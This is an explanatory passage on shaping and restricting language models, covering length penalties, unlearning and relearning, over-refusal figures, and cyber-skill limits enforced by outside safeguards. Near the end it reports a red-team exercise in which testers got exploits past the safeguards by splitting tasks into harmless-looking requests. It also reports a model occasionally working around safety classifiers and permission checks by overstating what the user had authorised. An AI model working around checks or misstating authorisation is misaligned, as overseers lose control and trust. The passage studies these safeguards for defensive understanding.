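Training a language model to give shorter answers can make it less accurate. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often makes models perform worse. According to *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025), the penalty can dominate once answers exceed a certain length, and accuracy then gradually falls. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that a model can sometimes cut its reasoning by 90 per cent and still answer correctly, but that accuracy collapses once answers become too short for the model's ability.

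A length penalty can also prevent a side effect. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without the penalty wrote longer and longer final answers while its reasoning stayed about the same length, apparently because the reward favoured long answers. With the penalty, both grew at a reasonable rate.

Penalising what a model writes in its visible reasoning may change the writing without changing the model's behaviour. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, reported that it still avoided training on this reasoning.

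The comparison with game programs is partly an inference. A chess program applies a changed score while choosing a move, whereas in these experiments the search for higher scores happens during training, and the finished model never has to calculate the penalty. Calculations for a planner can therefore suggest which habits a penalty rewards, but not when training will find them or whether training will collapse. None of these experiments tests for a counterpart of the Beal effect, in which searching ahead produces useful play even from random scores.

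### Unlearning

Developers may want a model to lose dangerous knowledge altogether, while keeping everything else. Unlearning is further training for this purpose. One of the simplest methods is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training:

1. The developers collect a forget set, which contains texts with the knowledge they want to remove.
2. The model reads these texts and assigns a probability p to each token that actually comes next.
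3. The developers calculate the loss, −log p, which ordinary training would reduce.
4. They change every parameter slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat.

A language model's loss on a token has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when the token's probability is 50 per cent, 4.6 at 1 per cent and 9.2 at 0.01 per cent. Training to increase the loss on unwanted text can therefore keep lowering the text's probability long after the model has stopped producing it. This method also doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

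To limit the damage, developers often combine this with ordinary training on a retain set of texts that the model should still handle well. Suppose they lower the poison score in the toy model to 1 and keep the medicine score at 2. The smallest change that achieves this lowers a by a third and b by two thirds, and raises c by a third. The score on a question about pesticides that also depends on a, but appears in neither set, still falls by a third of a point. The retain set protects what the developers thought to include, much as an objective protects only the attributes it mentions.

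*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes standard unlearning methods as effective when the target is separate from other knowledge, as with the biographies of invented authors, but severely damaging to neighbouring subjects when the target is hazardous knowledge that overlaps with legitimate expertise. Several recent benchmarks built to measure this overlap show the same pattern. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) cites studies in which removing one fact damaged the model's knowledge of others that a reader could infer from it.

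Broad tests can easily miss such damage. Suppose a general exam has 1,000 questions, of which 20 are about virology. If unlearning lowers a model's virology score from 70 to 30 per cent, its overall score falls by only 0.8 points. *PreUnlearn* (2026) therefore separately measures knowledge of the target, the rest of its field and distant fields, and tries to predict the damage before unlearning begins.

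The model may also regain what it unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines how unlearned material returns when developers later fine-tune a model on harmless text. It cites a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger, who made a model unlearn the business questions in a standard exam and found that training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry could undo this. Chemistry texts don't contain the business answers, so if training on them brought those answers back, much of the knowledge must still have been in the parameters.

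Shared parameters would produce this effect. In the toy model, unlearning without a retain set left the shared parameter a at 0.5, the poison score at 1 and the medicine score at 1.5. If somebody later trains the model until its medicine score is back at 2, a and c each rise by 0.25. The rise in a also raises the poison score to 1.25, even though the training used no text about poisons.

Earlier researchers mostly attributed relearning to later training on related topics. For example, training on text about a novel's characters could bring back passages from the novel. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* instead emphasises sentence structure, because training on sentences built like the forgotten ones changes the parameters in similar directions to training on the forgotten sentences themselves. If that is right, developers can't prevent relearning just by keeping the forgotten topic out of later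 training.

The chess network Maia-2 also kept knowledge it didn't use when set to play at a low skill level. An unlearning test that only asks the model questions can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge the model has stopped using.

### Refusing too much

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This can cause over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A model that has learned to refuse questions about poisoning people might also refuse a parent who asks which garden plants are poisonous.

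In current models, this has become rare on at least one set of tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on single requests in seven languages. One set of requests was clearly harmful, and the other was harmless but touched on sensitive subjects. Anthropic tested each model with and without the system prompt, the instructions that its website adds before every conversation:

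| Model | Harmless response to harmful request, no prompt | With prompt | Refusal of harmless request, no prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt made all four models safer on harmful requests, but it also made them refuse more harmless ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If Fable 5.1 received 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects and 1 in 100 were harmful, the prompt would prevent about 49 harmful responses and cause about 337 unnecessary refusals.

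Different training can avoid this tradeoff. Without the prompt, Fable 5 responded safely slightly more often than Sonnet 5 and almost never refused a harmless request. But these figures don't isolate the effect of refusal training, because Anthropic doesn't compare each model with a version that never had it. Anthropic also counted some responses as harmful because, after refusing a request about illegal drugs, they gave practical advice on reducing the danger, so Fable 5.1 would score higher on harmful requests under a more lenient rule.

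### Holding back one skill

Cybersecurity skills are hard to restrict because defenders and attackers need many of the same ones. According to ITPro, Anthropic said that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi read the published tests as showing cyber ability similar to the previous model's, while other capabilities had improved.

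A successful reduction would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary training that improved other skills more. To tell which was the cause, Anthropic would need a second model trained the same way but without the reduction. Anthropic reported that the next model, Opus 4.8, scored somewhat higher than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests run without safeguards, so cyber ability didn't stay at the reduced level for long.

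With Opus 5, Anthropic took a milder approach and did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presented its weaker ability to exploit software flaws as intentional. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, a more capable model released only to selected partners. All these results are without safeguards:

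| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Complete exploits in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Leaving out the cyber training may have caused part of this gap, though the two models also differ in other ways. Holding back a single skill this way may still be difficult. The share of successful Firefox exploits rose about sixfold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 without deliberate training on such tasks, and Anthropic attributes such skills to general improvements in the model.

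The size of the gap also depends on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute had an early version of Opus 5 attack several simulated networks and found that it performed similarly to Mythos 5. In one simulation of a company network, the early version completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts.

### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic has also restricted a model without changing its parameters. Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and Mythos 5.1, which is open only to approved users, have identical parameters but different safeguards. For cybersecurity, a simple detector uses the model's internal activity to screen all conversations. It passes suspicious ones to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, the older Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had a similar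 arrangement, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it also covered some requests about biology and chemistry.

The restriction greatly reduces cyber ability. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 Firefox trials, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't report cyber scores for Fable 5.1 because its safeguards triggered in all the cyber tests, so the scores would in effect be Opus 4.8's. When the safeguards don't trigger, users get the newer model's full ability. Anthropic can also lift the restriction for an approved security team without retraining the model or risking damage to its other skills.

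This approach also causes a form of over-refusal. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, so its safeguards still block some harmless work. They do this less often than Fable 5's safeguards did at launch, but they are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic turned these safeguards off for the over-refusal tests in the earlier table, so Fable 5.1's score of 0 per cent doesn't include such blocks.

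People can also look for requests that the safeguards allow. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by splitting the work into requests that each looked acceptable and using a second, weaker model for the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help.

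A model may try to work around an outside filter, because the filter leaves its objective unchanged. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and a few of another kind made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

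Safeguards outside the model also depend on the developer controlling access, because anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the model without those safeguards. A developer who publishes the parameters therefore has to build any restriction into the model itself, and someone else may remove it by training the model further.
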